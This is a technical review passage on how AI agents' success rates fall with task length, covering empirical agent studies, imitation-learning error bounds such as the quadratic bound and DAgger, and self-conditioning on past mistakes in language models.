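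Shared causes can also create a false relationship between length and success. Khanal and colleagues ran a preliminary test of three models on 19 tasks, using free accounts with a daily request limit. The accounts reached the limit after the short tasks but before the long ones. This left long tasks underrepresented in the results and inflated the apparent success rate by up to 15%. If the researchers had counted the interrupted runs as failures, long tasks would have looked harder than they were. They excluded these runs and switched to paid access for the main study.

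Errors may also be correlated between copies of an agent, which matters for designs that have copies vote on each step. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes that calls to a model with different random seeds err independently, but a misleading file can cause every copy that reads it to err.

### Does success fall faster than geometrically?

Since heterogeneity and common causes slow the decay, a success rate that fell faster than geometrically would need another explanation. Khanal and colleagues report such a result in their main study. They built 396 tasks, 33 for each combination of three subjects (software engineering, web research and document processing) and four lengths. Length was the time a person would need: up to 5 minutes (short), 5 to 30 minutes (medium), 30 minutes to 2 hours (long), or more than 2 hours (very long). Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each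 of two harnesses, one of which gave the agent a notepad. A few runs were lost, leaving 23,392. Programs graded the end state wherever possible.

In the plain harness, the models completed an average of 76.3% of short tasks, 59.8% of medium ones, 50.5% of long ones and 52.1% of very long ones. To test for geometric decay, Khanal and colleagues treat a medium task as two short tasks in a row, and a long task as four. Mistral Nemo completed 53.5% of short tasks, so it should have completed 0.535² = 28.6% of medium ones, but it completed only 12.1%. Qwen3 30B should have completed 33.0% of long tasks but completed 22.2%. They attribute these shortfalls to positively correlated errors, because an agent that has made a mistake tends to persist in it.

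#### The derivation

This explanation conflicts with the two-step example, in which positive correlation raises the success rate. In an appendix, Khanal and colleagues try to derive the effect mathematically. They write ε for the probability that a step fails and ρε² for the covariance between any two failures. They correctly show that a positive covariance increases the variance of the number of failed steps. From this they conclude that the probability of getting all T steps right is at most

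exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2).

Suppose two steps always fail together, with ε = 0.1 and a covariance of 0.09. The supposed upper limit is then exp(−0.2 − 0.09) = 0.75, but the true probability that both succeed is 0.90. The covariance term has the wrong sign. With a plus sign, the expression gives 0.896, which is about right. Higher variance means more runs with many errors, but since the average number of errors hasn't changed, there must also be more runs with few or none.

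A stronger claim in the main text is that correlation makes the probability of failure grow at least as fast as ε × e^(ρT). A probability cannot grow this way indefinitely, because the expression eventually exceeds 1. Correlation also cannot raise the probability of failure above the earlier bound, Tε.

Agents may well persist in their errors, but persistence alone can't make success decay faster than geometrically, because the first error is already fatal in the geometric model. Success would decay faster only if the risk of a fatal error rose during the run. A harmless early error might raise that risk by making the model more prone to serious mistakes later, which researchers can test by planting errors in a model's context.

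#### The data

The evidence for a faster decay is also weaker than the two examples suggest. The table shows the same test for all ten models, using the success rates that Khanal and colleagues report. The predicted success rate is the short-task rate squared for medium tasks and raised to the fourth power for long ones.

| Model | Short, observed | Medium, predicted | Medium, observed | Long, predicted | Long, observed |
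|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 86.3% | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 88.2% | 96.0% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 88.2% | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 90.1% | 89.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 65.3% | 59.6% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 55.8% | 44.4% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
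| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 57.5% | 47.5% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 28.6% | 12.1% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 6.4% | 9.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Six of the ten models fall below the prediction on medium tasks, some by less than the margin of error. On long tasks, eight do better than predicted, including Mistral Nemo, which served as an example of faster decay on medium tasks.

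The result also depends on the assumption that a long task is four times as long as a short one. In human time, the ratio is at least six, since short tasks take at most 5 minutes and long ones at least 30. With a ratio of six, the predictions for long tasks are low enough that all ten models beat them. In tool calls, the ratio varies by subject. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task taking a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same duration needs 15 to 25.

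The average score, which gives partial credit for completed subtasks, fell from 0.90 on short software tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks. Six of the ten models also completed more very long tasks than long ones. This could not happen on a survival curve for a single kind of task, because such a curve can never rise.

The simplest explanation for the steep drops is that longer tasks have harder steps. A short software task in the study might involve a single faulty line, whereas a long one might require adding a login system across four parts of a web application. The share of runs that ended without completing any subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. An agent that fails at the first subtask has had relatively little time to accumulate errors, so these figures suggest that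 the long tasks were harder from the beginning, although Khanal and colleagues take them as a direct sign of correlation between steps.

The harness may have added to the effect. It stopped a run after a fixed number of steps (the paper gives both 50 and 70) or when the input reached 120,000 tokens. Long tasks are more likely to reach these limits, even if the agent makes no mistakes.

Khanal and colleagues also found that the variance of outcomes grew with task length for the four strongest models and shrank for the weakest. This mostly follows from the average success rates. A pass-or-fail outcome with success rate s has a variance of s(1 − s), which is highest when s is 50%. Qwen3 32B completed 72.7% of the short and medium tasks and 48.8% of the longer ones. From these averages, the variance should grow by a factor of 1.26, which is the factor reported. For MiniMax M2.5, the expected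 factor is 2.4 and the reported factor is 2.6. The change in variance is therefore almost no evidence of how errors at different steps are related.

### Tasks with a known number of steps

A cleaner test would use tasks with a known number of steps, all of the same kind. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports such a test, with nine models and 10,664 runs. The open models ranged from 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters. In three of the four kinds of task, the model works through a given series of operations, updating account balances, tracking a variable among distractions, or editing a short string. In the fourth, it uses a tool to follow a hidden chain of nodes, and can't plan ahead because each node reveals only the next.

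Mittal compared three shapes for the decline in success: geometric, linear, and a threshold beyond which performance collapses. The geometric curve scored best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The criterion ranks the candidates but doesn't show that the best one fits well. None of the three curves has the falling hazard rate that heterogeneity produces.

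#### A cliff in the chain-following task

On the chain-following task, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 100% of runs at 2 steps, 100% at 4, 87% at 8 and 13% at 16. A geometric curve that passes through 87% at 8 steps would give 0.87² = 76% at 16, and one that passes through 13% at 16 steps would give only 36% at 8. No constant per-step error rate fits both results even roughly. The curve is a cliff, as Mittal says of this model, but the paper still concludes that agents decay geometrically.

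All the success rates in this part of the study are multiples of one-fifteenth, after rounding, which suggests only 15 runs for each model at each length. The 95% confidence intervals would then be about 62% to 96% for the result at 8 steps and 4% to 38% for the one at 16. That drop is too large to be due to chance, but much of the finer detail in the other curves may be, such as Qwen2.5-7B's rise from 7% at 4 steps to 33% at 16.

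A cliff requires a hazard rate that rises sharply with length. The build-up of small inaccuracies that Raju and Netrapalli propose could cause such a rise, but we can't tell from Mittal's study whether this happened.

#### Step accuracy and the hazard rate

Mittal also argues that the hazard rises within runs. In the longer tasks, the share of correct steps averaged 0.58 in the first third of a run and 0.44 in the last third. But this share includes steps taken after an error, so it doesn't measure the hazard. If the agent can't recover, the share must fall as more runs go wrong, even if the hazard stays the same.

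This effect can be large. Suppose a task has 30 steps, the hazard rate is 2% throughout, and every step after the first error is also wrong. On average, 90% of the first ten steps are then correct, compared with 60% of the last ten. Mittal observes that agents rarely recovered after an error, so this effect probably explains at least part of the measured decline.

The first error comes, on average, about a third of the way through a run, which isn't evidence of a rising hazard either. A constant hazard would put it at about the same point if runs would average two errors each, and a steeply rising hazard would tend to put it later.

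#### A projection that doesn't follow from its average

Mittal reports a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and uses "the geometric law" to project success rates of 0.42 for 8 steps, 0.33 for 20, 0.30 for 30 and 0.24 for 100. These forecasts are puzzling, because 0.61^8 is only 0.02 and 0.61^100 is effectively zero.

Mittal probably raised each combination's own reliability to the power H and then averaged the results. This is a guess, since the paper does not describe the calculation, but this method can easily produce such numbers. Suppose that 22% of the combinations are almost perfectly reliable, 23% have a per-step reliability of 0.98, and the remaining 55% have a per-step reliability of about 0.30. The mean reliability is then 0.61, and the average success rate is 42% at 8 steps and 25% at 100.

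If this is what happened, the projections illustrate Jensen's inequality and contradict the claim that a single reliability figure determines the decline. They imply a pooled hazard of about 10% per step over the first 8 steps and about 0.6% per step from step 8 to step 100. A company can't infer from them that its own agent will complete 24% of its 100-step tasks, because the rate could be close to 100% or zero depending on the agent and the task.

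#### Steps or context length?

The prompt grows as a run gets longer, so a rising hazard could come from the number of steps or the length of the prompt. Mittal tried to separate these two causes by presenting the same operations in three ways. In the natural version, the model received one operation per turn and saw the whole history. In the compressed version, it saw only recent history and a record of the current state. In the padded version, it received all the operations at once and answered in a single turn.

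The natural version had the highest success rate at every length. With each doubling of the number of operations, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) fell by 0.44 in the natural version, 0.69 in the compressed one and 0.40 in the padded one. The padded version's decline did not differ significantly from the natural version's. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, not the length of the context.

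The result is a useful warning against cutting an agent's history carelessly. It is less convincing as evidence about causes, because compression both shortened the prompt and removed the model's earlier reasoning, which the model may have needed. Long prompts could have been harmful, but less harmful than losing that reasoning.

The study is also limited because its tasks are artificial, nearly all the models date from 2024, and the budget for the chain-following task ran out before the longest runs. In 21% of runs, the model produced output at least once that the harness couldn't interpret as an action, so some of the failures concern the format of an answer more than its content. The results still have some value, but they provide little evidence of how far a current model could get in a real software project.

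### Telling the explanations apart

Neither study could separate heterogeneity from a changing hazard using average success rates alone. Repeated runs of the same task can help. If each task has its own constant hazard rate, a single run should succeed at length 2H exactly as often as two separate runs of the same task both succeed at length H, because the total risk is the same.

With the Beta(1, 99) rates from above, now varying between tasks, both probabilities are 99/299, or 33%, for H = 100. The hazard must be rising within tasks if single runs at the doubled length succeed less often than that, and falling if they succeed more often. Zhao derives a more general form of this comparison and applies it to METR's public records, finding no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older of two data releases, the results for five leading models pointed to a rising hazard,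 but in the newer release the result depended on how METR had estimated the human working times.

The test requires three strong assumptions. Runs of the same task must be independent once the task's difficulty is fixed, the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, and a long task must be like a short one that continues for more steps. If longer tasks have harder steps, as they seem to have in the study by Khanal and colleagues, the test will show a rising hazard even when the hazard within each task is constant.

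The test also goes wrong if the hidden error rate varies between runs of the same task. Chen and colleagues describe a possible case in the simulated vending business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that derailed and rarely recovered. If each run in the Beta example drew its own rate, two 100-step runs would both succeed 25% of the time, but a 200-step run would succeed 33% of the time, so the test would indicate a falling hazard. Success and failure alone can't distinguish a run that was safe from the start from one that became safer along the way. Signs of trouble during the run might help distinguish them, and Chen and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents showed measurable strain before they failed.

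Researchers can also estimate the hazard at each step directly. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for a different event, the first time an agent makes a claim that ends its part in a 20-step episode. Its statistical model has a separate term for each step, so the hazard can rise or fall in any pattern, and it accounts for runs that end without the event. The same method would work for first errors if someone has checked every step. Hidden differences between runs would still make the pooled hazard fall, so the estimates would also need repeated runs.

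Zhao recommends experiments that stop the same task at several lengths and repeat each version many times. This keeps the early steps identical, unlike Khanal and colleagues' comparison of short and long tasks. The table lists what each explanation predicts for a graph of ln S(H) against H, where S(H) is the average success rate at H steps. Geometric decay is a straight line on this graph.

| Explanation | Shape of ln S(H) | Measurement that would identify it |
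|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent error rates | Straight line with slope ln(1 − p) | The hazard is the same at every position, and repeated runs of a task agree no more often than chance |
| Constant rates that differ between tasks | Steep at first, then flatter | Two runs of H steps both succeed as often as one run of 2H steps, and more often than S(H)² |
| One fault that ruins some runs at the start | Immediate drop, then a straight line | The drop disappears when researchers remove the fault and repeat the same tasks |
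| Hazard that rises with position | Shallow at first, then steeper | On one task with equally hard steps, error-free runs are more likely to err late than early |
| Harder steps in longer tasks | Steeper at greater lengths when each length uses different tasks | Long tasks have a higher hazard from the first step, and cutting them short does not lower it |
| Small inaccuracies that build up to a threshold | Almost flat, then a sudden fall | Many runs at closely spaced lengths show a cliff, and the hazard is near zero before it |

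## Compounding error in imitation learning

The geometric model covers a task only up to the first wrong step. Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs have long studied what happens next, because a program that learned by copying an expert may not have been trained for situations the expert never encountered.

In *imitation learning*, a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains a model to predict the expert's action in each situation. The trained model is a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions. A driving policy, for example, might learn from camera images paired with a human driver's steering angles. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so hardly any of the images show the view from its edge. If a slightly wrong angle takes the car there, the policy has to steer from a view it has barely trained on, and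 its next action is more likely to be wrong as well. The policy's own actions have caused a *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the situations in training and those in use.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from compounding errors can grow with the square of a run's length. A run lasts T steps, fixed in advance, so T is also the horizon H. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of a run. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, measured on *situations the expert encounters*. A developer can estimate ε by testing the policy on held-out demonstrations, but ε may be much lower than the error rate in the policy's own runs.

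Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and the policy's error rate is ε at every step. The argument then has three parts:

1. Until its first error, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a situation the expert would encounter. The probability that the first error comes at step t is therefore at most ε.
2. After that error, ε is no guide to how the policy will behave. In the worst case, every step from t onwards costs 1 more than it would have cost the expert, which adds T − t + 1.
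3. Multiplying the probability by the cost and adding up all the steps gives an excess cost of at most εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2.

If ε is only an average over the steps, the worst case is about twice as bad. All the errors could fall on the first step, so that a share Tε of runs goes wrong immediately and each of these runs loses all T steps. This gives the usual form of the bound, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate as

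J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

One factor, Tε, is the familiar upper limit on the share of runs with any error, so the bound holds even if errors aren't independent. The other factor, T, is the most a run can lose.

Real prediction problems can come close to this worst case. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. With the correct previous item as input, it errs at rate ε. When it has to use its own previous output instead, the expected number of mistakes is

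T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T + 1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

This formula follows if each item has two possible values and a slip flips every later item until another slip flips them back. For ε = 0.1% and T = 100, the model makes 4.7 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 when it always receives the correct previous item.

### Two scores for the same runs

The quadratic bound may seem to contradict geometric decay, but the two describe different scores. Suppose that the hazard rate of a first error is ε = 0.1% at every step and that a run loses every step from its first error onwards. In 100 steps, 0.999^100 = 90.5% of runs have no error. The average number of steps lost is

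(1 − 0.999^1) + (1 − 0.999^2) + … + (1 − 0.999^100) = 4.9.

The 9.5% of runs that go wrong lose about 51 steps on average, because the first error is almost equally likely to come at any point in the run.

| Run length T | Runs with no error | Average steps lost | Bound εT(T + 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 81.9% | 18.8 | 20.1 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 368 | 501 |
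| 10,000 | 0.005% | 9,001 | 50,005 |

The share of runs with no error is the height of the survival curve at step T, and the average number of steps lost is the area above the curve up to that step. When T doubles from 100 to 200, the share of failed runs roughly doubles, from 9.5% to 18.1%, but the average number of lost steps almost quadruples, because more runs fail and those that fail lose more steps on average.

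The quadratic growth eventually stops because a run can't lose more steps than it has. By 10,000 steps, nearly every run goes wrong early, and the loss grows in proportion to T. The general bound, T²ε, becomes uninformative once T reaches 1/ε, or 1,000 steps in this example.

The quadratic bound applies to tasks in which every step is scored, such as keeping a car on the road. An agent that is graded pass or fail only at the end can lose at most one point per run, so the same argument gives a bound of Tε. The quadratic bound therefore doesn't imply that such an agent's failure rate grows with the square of the task's length.

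### DAgger

If the trouble comes from situations that the expert never visits, one remedy is to collect training data in the situations the policy visits. An early algorithm by Ross and Bagnell did this by training a separate policy for each step, which is impractical for long runs. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, trains a single policy in a loop:

1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm trains a first policy on the expert's actions.
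2. The policy performs the task, and the algorithm records every situation it reaches, including those its own mistakes led to.
3. The expert states what action it would have taken in each of these situations.
4. The algorithm adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 4 and finally keeps the policy that does best in validation.

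In the early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions, because a poor policy might otherwise spend most of its time in situations that a better one would never reach. In the driving example, the second round would add images from the edge of the lane, each paired with the steering angle that brings the car back.

The improved bound depends on how much a single wrong action costs if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let u be the largest such cost, and let ε now be the error rate in the situations that *the policy itself* reaches. Imagine that the policy controls the first t steps of a run and the expert controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later replaces one of the expert's actions with one of the policy's. This makes a difference only if the two actions differ, which happens with probability ε on average, and then it adds at most u to the total cost. Getting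 from a run controlled entirely by the expert to one controlled entirely by the policy takes T such moves, so

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

With ε = 0.1%, T = 100 and u = 3, the excess cost is at most 0.3 steps, compared with 10 under the quadratic bound. DAgger can teach a policy to recover from mistakes as an expert would, but this doesn't help when even the expert couldn't recover. If a wrong action can send the car off a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

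The guarantee also requires a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT, and the expert has to label the situations collected in every round. The ε in the guarantee is the error rate of the best single policy on the whole collection, which may be higher than its error rate on the expert's situations alone because there is more to learn. Ross and colleagues report that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros.

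### How many demonstrations a long task needs

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given, but a developer usually starts with a fixed number of demonstrations, and the error rate depends on how much the policy can learn from them. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that, under some conditions, behaviour cloning needs no more demonstrations for a long task than for a short one.

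This version of behaviour cloning uses the *log loss*. If the policy gave probability q to the expert's action, the penalty for that step is ln(1/q). Language models learn to predict text with the same loss. The penalties over a demonstration add up to ln(1/P), where P is the product of the probabilities the policy gave to each action, so minimising the sum makes whole demonstrations as probable as possible.

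For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected reward of the policy falls short of the expert's by at most

8R × ln(2|Π|/δ)/n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total reward a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of different policies that the model could represent. (For neural networks, which can represent infinitely many, other measures of complexity take the place of ln|Π|.) The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula. For a pass-or-fail task, R is 1.

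The proof bounds the probability that the policy and the expert disagree at least once in a run. This probability is the same whether the expert or the policy is in control, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement, so distribution shift can't affect it. With n demonstrations, the probability is at most a constant times ln|Π|/n, however long the run is.

Earlier analyses instead bounded the error rate per step, ε, by about ln|Π|/n, then multiplied by T to cover a whole run. Either the bound on ε or the multiplication by T can give an accurate estimate, but for a policy trained this way they can't both do so. If ε is close to ln|Π|/n, the errors must be concentrated in a few runs, like the 10 ruined runs out of 1,000 in the earlier example of correlated errors, and the probability that a run contains any error is far below Tε. If the errors are spread over many runs,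 ε must be much lower than ln|Π|/n.

The table shows how many times more demonstrations each bound requires when the run length doubles and the allowed shortfall in total reward stays the same.

| Analysis | Pass-or-fail task | Reward at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier bound | 2 times | 4 times |
| Log loss, same model parameters at every step | No more | 2 times |
| Log loss, separate parameters for each step | 2 times | 4 times |

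The result for shared parameters assumes that the model can represent the expert's policy. If even the best policy available to the model has a fixed error rate ε in the expert's situations, the loss can again grow with the run length T, like Tε on a pass-or-fail task and like T²ε on a task with rewards at every step. Foster and colleagues recover a bound without T only under the stricter condition that the best available policy is close to the expert over whole runs.

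Imitation is also harder when the expert's behaviour is partly random, because the learner's shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. If every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with the square of the run length, even if the learner can query the expert as in DAgger.

With shared parameters, no such interactive method can improve on behaviour cloning for every kind of policy, but it can help a great deal in particular cases. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger can learn the correction instead of the difficult first action, which behaviour cloning has to learn.

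Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They varied the run length from 50 to 500 steps for a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, scaling the reward so that the expert's total stayed the same. The shortfall hardly changed for the walking figure and fell slightly for Beamrider. But when they trained a small language model to close brackets in the correct order, it did worse on longer strings. They attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex policy, and the expert network's weights did grow with string length. This is compatible with the theory, but a bound without T is of limited help if longer tasks are also harder to learn.

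#### Demonstrations with mistakes in them

The theory becomes much less favourable if the demonstrations contain slips that the policy should not copy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who takes a random action with probability η at each step. To do as well as the expert would without these slips, behaviour cloning needs a number of demonstrations that grows like (1 − η)^(−T). This is the reciprocal of the geometric formula (1 − η)^T, which here gives the probability that a demonstration of T steps contains no slip. At η = 5% and T = 100, only about 0.6% of demonstrations are free of slips.

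Asking the same unreliable expert about situations the policy itself reaches is far more efficient, because the number of rounds then grows at most with the square of T. For language models, this corresponds to *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model evaluates each token. Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and on school mathematics problems. Training on the student's own answers did substantially better than copying the teacher's when the teacher was noisy, and about equally well when it was not.

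### Continuous actions

A steering angle is a real number, so a policy will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. If every inexact match counts as an error, ε is 1 at every step, and neither the quadratic bound nor the one by Foster and colleagues is useful. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's, and shows that a tiny distance can grow exponentially during a run.

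A simplified version of their example has a single number x, the deviation from the right path, which changes according to

x(t + 1) = ±1.1 × x(t) + action.

The sign is the same throughout, but the policy's developer doesn't know it and can't learn it from the expert's demonstrations, because the expert stays at x = 0. Suppose the policy responds to a deviation x with an action of k times x. Each step then multiplies the deviation by either k + 1.1 or k − 1.1, depending on the sign. For any k, at least one of these factors has an absolute value of 1.1 or more. With the corresponding sign, an initial deviation of 0.001 grows to at least 0.12 after 50 steps and 14 after 100.

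In this example, the deviation would grow even if nobody acted. The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues is more surprising because it concerns systems in which disturbances die out both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. In some families of such systems, the policy's error in use is at least about 1.05^T times the best achievable error on the expert's situations, up to a ceiling. For T = 100, the factor is about 130. The theorem covers smooth policies that are deterministic or add the same kind of random noise everywhere. If disturbances can grow when nobody acts, the factor can be as large as 2^T, and no policy learned only from demonstrations avoids it in every such system.

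The instability in the main theorem comes from the policy's own corrections. A correction that steadies one system can destabilise another that looks identical in the demonstrations. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained an ordinary behaviour-cloning policy for one of these systems, its performance got worse even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies.

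These are worst cases. The simulated walking figure also has continuous actions but showed no such growth. In the one-number example, a policy with memory can avoid this growth by inferring the sign from the effect of its first action and then cancelling the deviation. More varied demonstrations also help, because they show how the expert responds to deviations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that sufficiently spread-out demonstrations limit the growth to a polynomial in T if the expert's corrections keep the system stable.

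Many robot policies also use *action chunking*, predicting several actions and carrying them out without observing the result of each. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that chunking and more varied data each prevent exponential growth in error under different conditions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that a delayed policy, which predicts the expert's actions from past states, reduces compounding error by exactly as much as chunking. This suggests that chunking's benefit doesn't come from making fewer decisions, and that the number of decisions may not be the cause in other cases where errors accumulate.

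Compounding error may not be the main reason that chunking helps. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), measures against compounding error changed the best chunk length only modestly. It mattered more whether the expert's actions depended on anything besides the current state. Compounding error played a large role only when the policy learned from just 100 demonstrations. A variant of DAgger also failed to stop some robots from repeating the same alignment movement.

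Another approach is to divide continuous actions into a finite number of bins, so that the learner can again match the expert exactly. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that log-loss cloning then needs a number of demonstrations that matches the known lower bounds. The rounding error grows only polynomially with the run length if disturbances die out and a small change in the situation rarely changes which action the policy selects. Ordinary smoothness, in which a small change in the situation leads to a small change in the action, is not enough.

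The apparently conflicting results rest on different assumptions. Ross and Bagnell keep the error rate per step fixed as runs get longer. Foster and colleagues keep the number of demonstrations fixed, so longer runs provide more decisions to learn from. Simchowitz and colleagues drop the assumption that a policy can match the expert exactly.

### Language-model agents

Cao and Xie note that training a language model to predict the next token can be viewed as behaviour cloning, with the people who wrote the text as the experts. Tokens are discrete, so the model can match them exactly, and it uses the same parameters at every position. The exponential result for continuous actions therefore doesn't apply directly to an agent that edits files or calls tools.

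Other favourable conditions probably don't hold. People write with knowledge that isn't on the page, so a model may be unable to represent what they do, however much text it reads. They also make mistakes, and different people continue the same text in different ways. It is safer to assume that some error rate per step will remain than to rely on a bound that doesn't depend on task length.

The quadratic bound, on the other hand, is probably too pessimistic about what happens after an error. It allows for a policy that fails at every remaining step because its training data contain no recoveries, but a language model's training data contain many. Programmers post error messages and receive corrections, and software project histories show bugs followed by fixes, so an agent whose test has just failed is in a situation that many people have written about. Recoveries from mistakes that produce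 no error message are probably much rarer in the data. When an agent has edited the wrong file and recorded in its notes that the work is done, there may be little in the text to indicate that anything needs correcting.

Developers also train many agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent attempts tasks and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. As in DAgger, the training data come from situations that the agent's own actions created, which removes much of the mismatch behind the quadratic bound. But the agent usually receives only a score, not an expert's correction for each situation. It can learn to recover from a mistake only if some of its attempts recover and the scoring rewards recovery. An agent trained on short tasks may also meet new situations in long ones, so training on its own attempts doesn't rule out distribution shift.

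The bound uTε holds however the agent was trained, as long as ε is its error rate in its own runs. Using the bound requires measuring that rate after mistakes as well as before them, because a test on clean histories gives only the rate before the first mistake.

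## How language models respond to their own mistakes

During training, a language model predicts each token of an existing text from the original tokens before it. In use, it has to continue its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*, which is distribution shift at the scale of single tokens. According to Sinha and colleagues, Ranzato and colleagues proposed in 2015 to address this by training language models with reinforcement learning, so that they encounter their own mistakes and learn to correct them. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues described how hallucinations can "snowball", with one false statement leading to others.

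For an agent, the practical question is how much its step error rate rises after a mistake. A rise has no effect on strict success, because the run has already failed, but it can greatly increase the number of wrong steps. Suppose an agent errs at 1% of steps until its first mistake and at a higher rate from then on. Over 100 steps, the results are:

| Error rate after the first mistake | Strict success | Average number of wrong steps | Strict success predicted from the average error rate |
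|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 5% | 37% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 20% | 37% | 8.0 | 0.03% |

The last column gives the geometric formula's estimate of strict success, using the share of wrong steps in the logs as the error rate per step. This estimate is too low when one mistake makes others more likely.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning and no recall of facts from training. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In the simplest version, the model receives one word per turn, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total, without writing out any reasoning. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

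The researchers score the replies in two ways. *Task accuracy* is the share of runs with no mistake so far. *Turn accuracy* is the share of runs in which the model correctly updates its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. A model that answers 89 and then 58 has made one mistake, not two. A fall in turn accuracy therefore means that models are making new mistakes, not just carrying old ones forward.

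The test covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All except the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. This implies an average hazard rate of at least 4.5% per turn, far higher than its first-turn accuracy would suggest.

Self-conditioning, a model's tendency to err more often when its context contains its own earlier errors, can't explain this drop. Task accuracy depends only on the chance of a mistake at each turn in runs with no earlier mistakes, where the model has no errors to condition on. The drop may be partly due to the first turn being easier than the rest. The total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number and repeat it.

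Sinha and colleagues also tested the operations separately. Models were almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. When they had to add a given number to a running total, accuracy declined slowly but was still much higher than on the full task. The main difficulty seems to be keeping track of the total while looking things up.

### Rewriting the history

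Turn accuracy also fell as runs went on. This could have happened because the prompt was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's mistakes. To separate these two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, controlled what fraction of them were wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100.

If the history contains no errors, past mistakes cannot explain a drop in accuracy from the first turn. Sinha and colleagues attribute this drop to the length of the context, although larger totals may also contribute. After 100 turns, a typical total is several hundred, which is harder to add to than a two-digit number. Any further drop in accuracy as the share of wrong replies in the history increases is self-conditioning.

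Sinha and colleagues found both effects, but only the first shrank in larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the researchers added errors to it. The researchers suggest that this is a side effect of the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. Models do this by continuing the pattern they find there, and larger models do it better. If the pattern includes mistakes, the most likely continuation includes them too.

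This experiment supports a causal claim because the researchers chose the error rate themselves, regardless of how hard a run was.

It is less clear how large the effect would be in a real agent, partly because the model may treat wrong replies as evidence about the task. If half the totals in a conversation don't follow from the dictionary, that is some evidence that the rule isn't simple addition. An agent that errs on 2% of steps would have only about two mistakes in its history by step 100, so the effect at low error rates matters most in practice.

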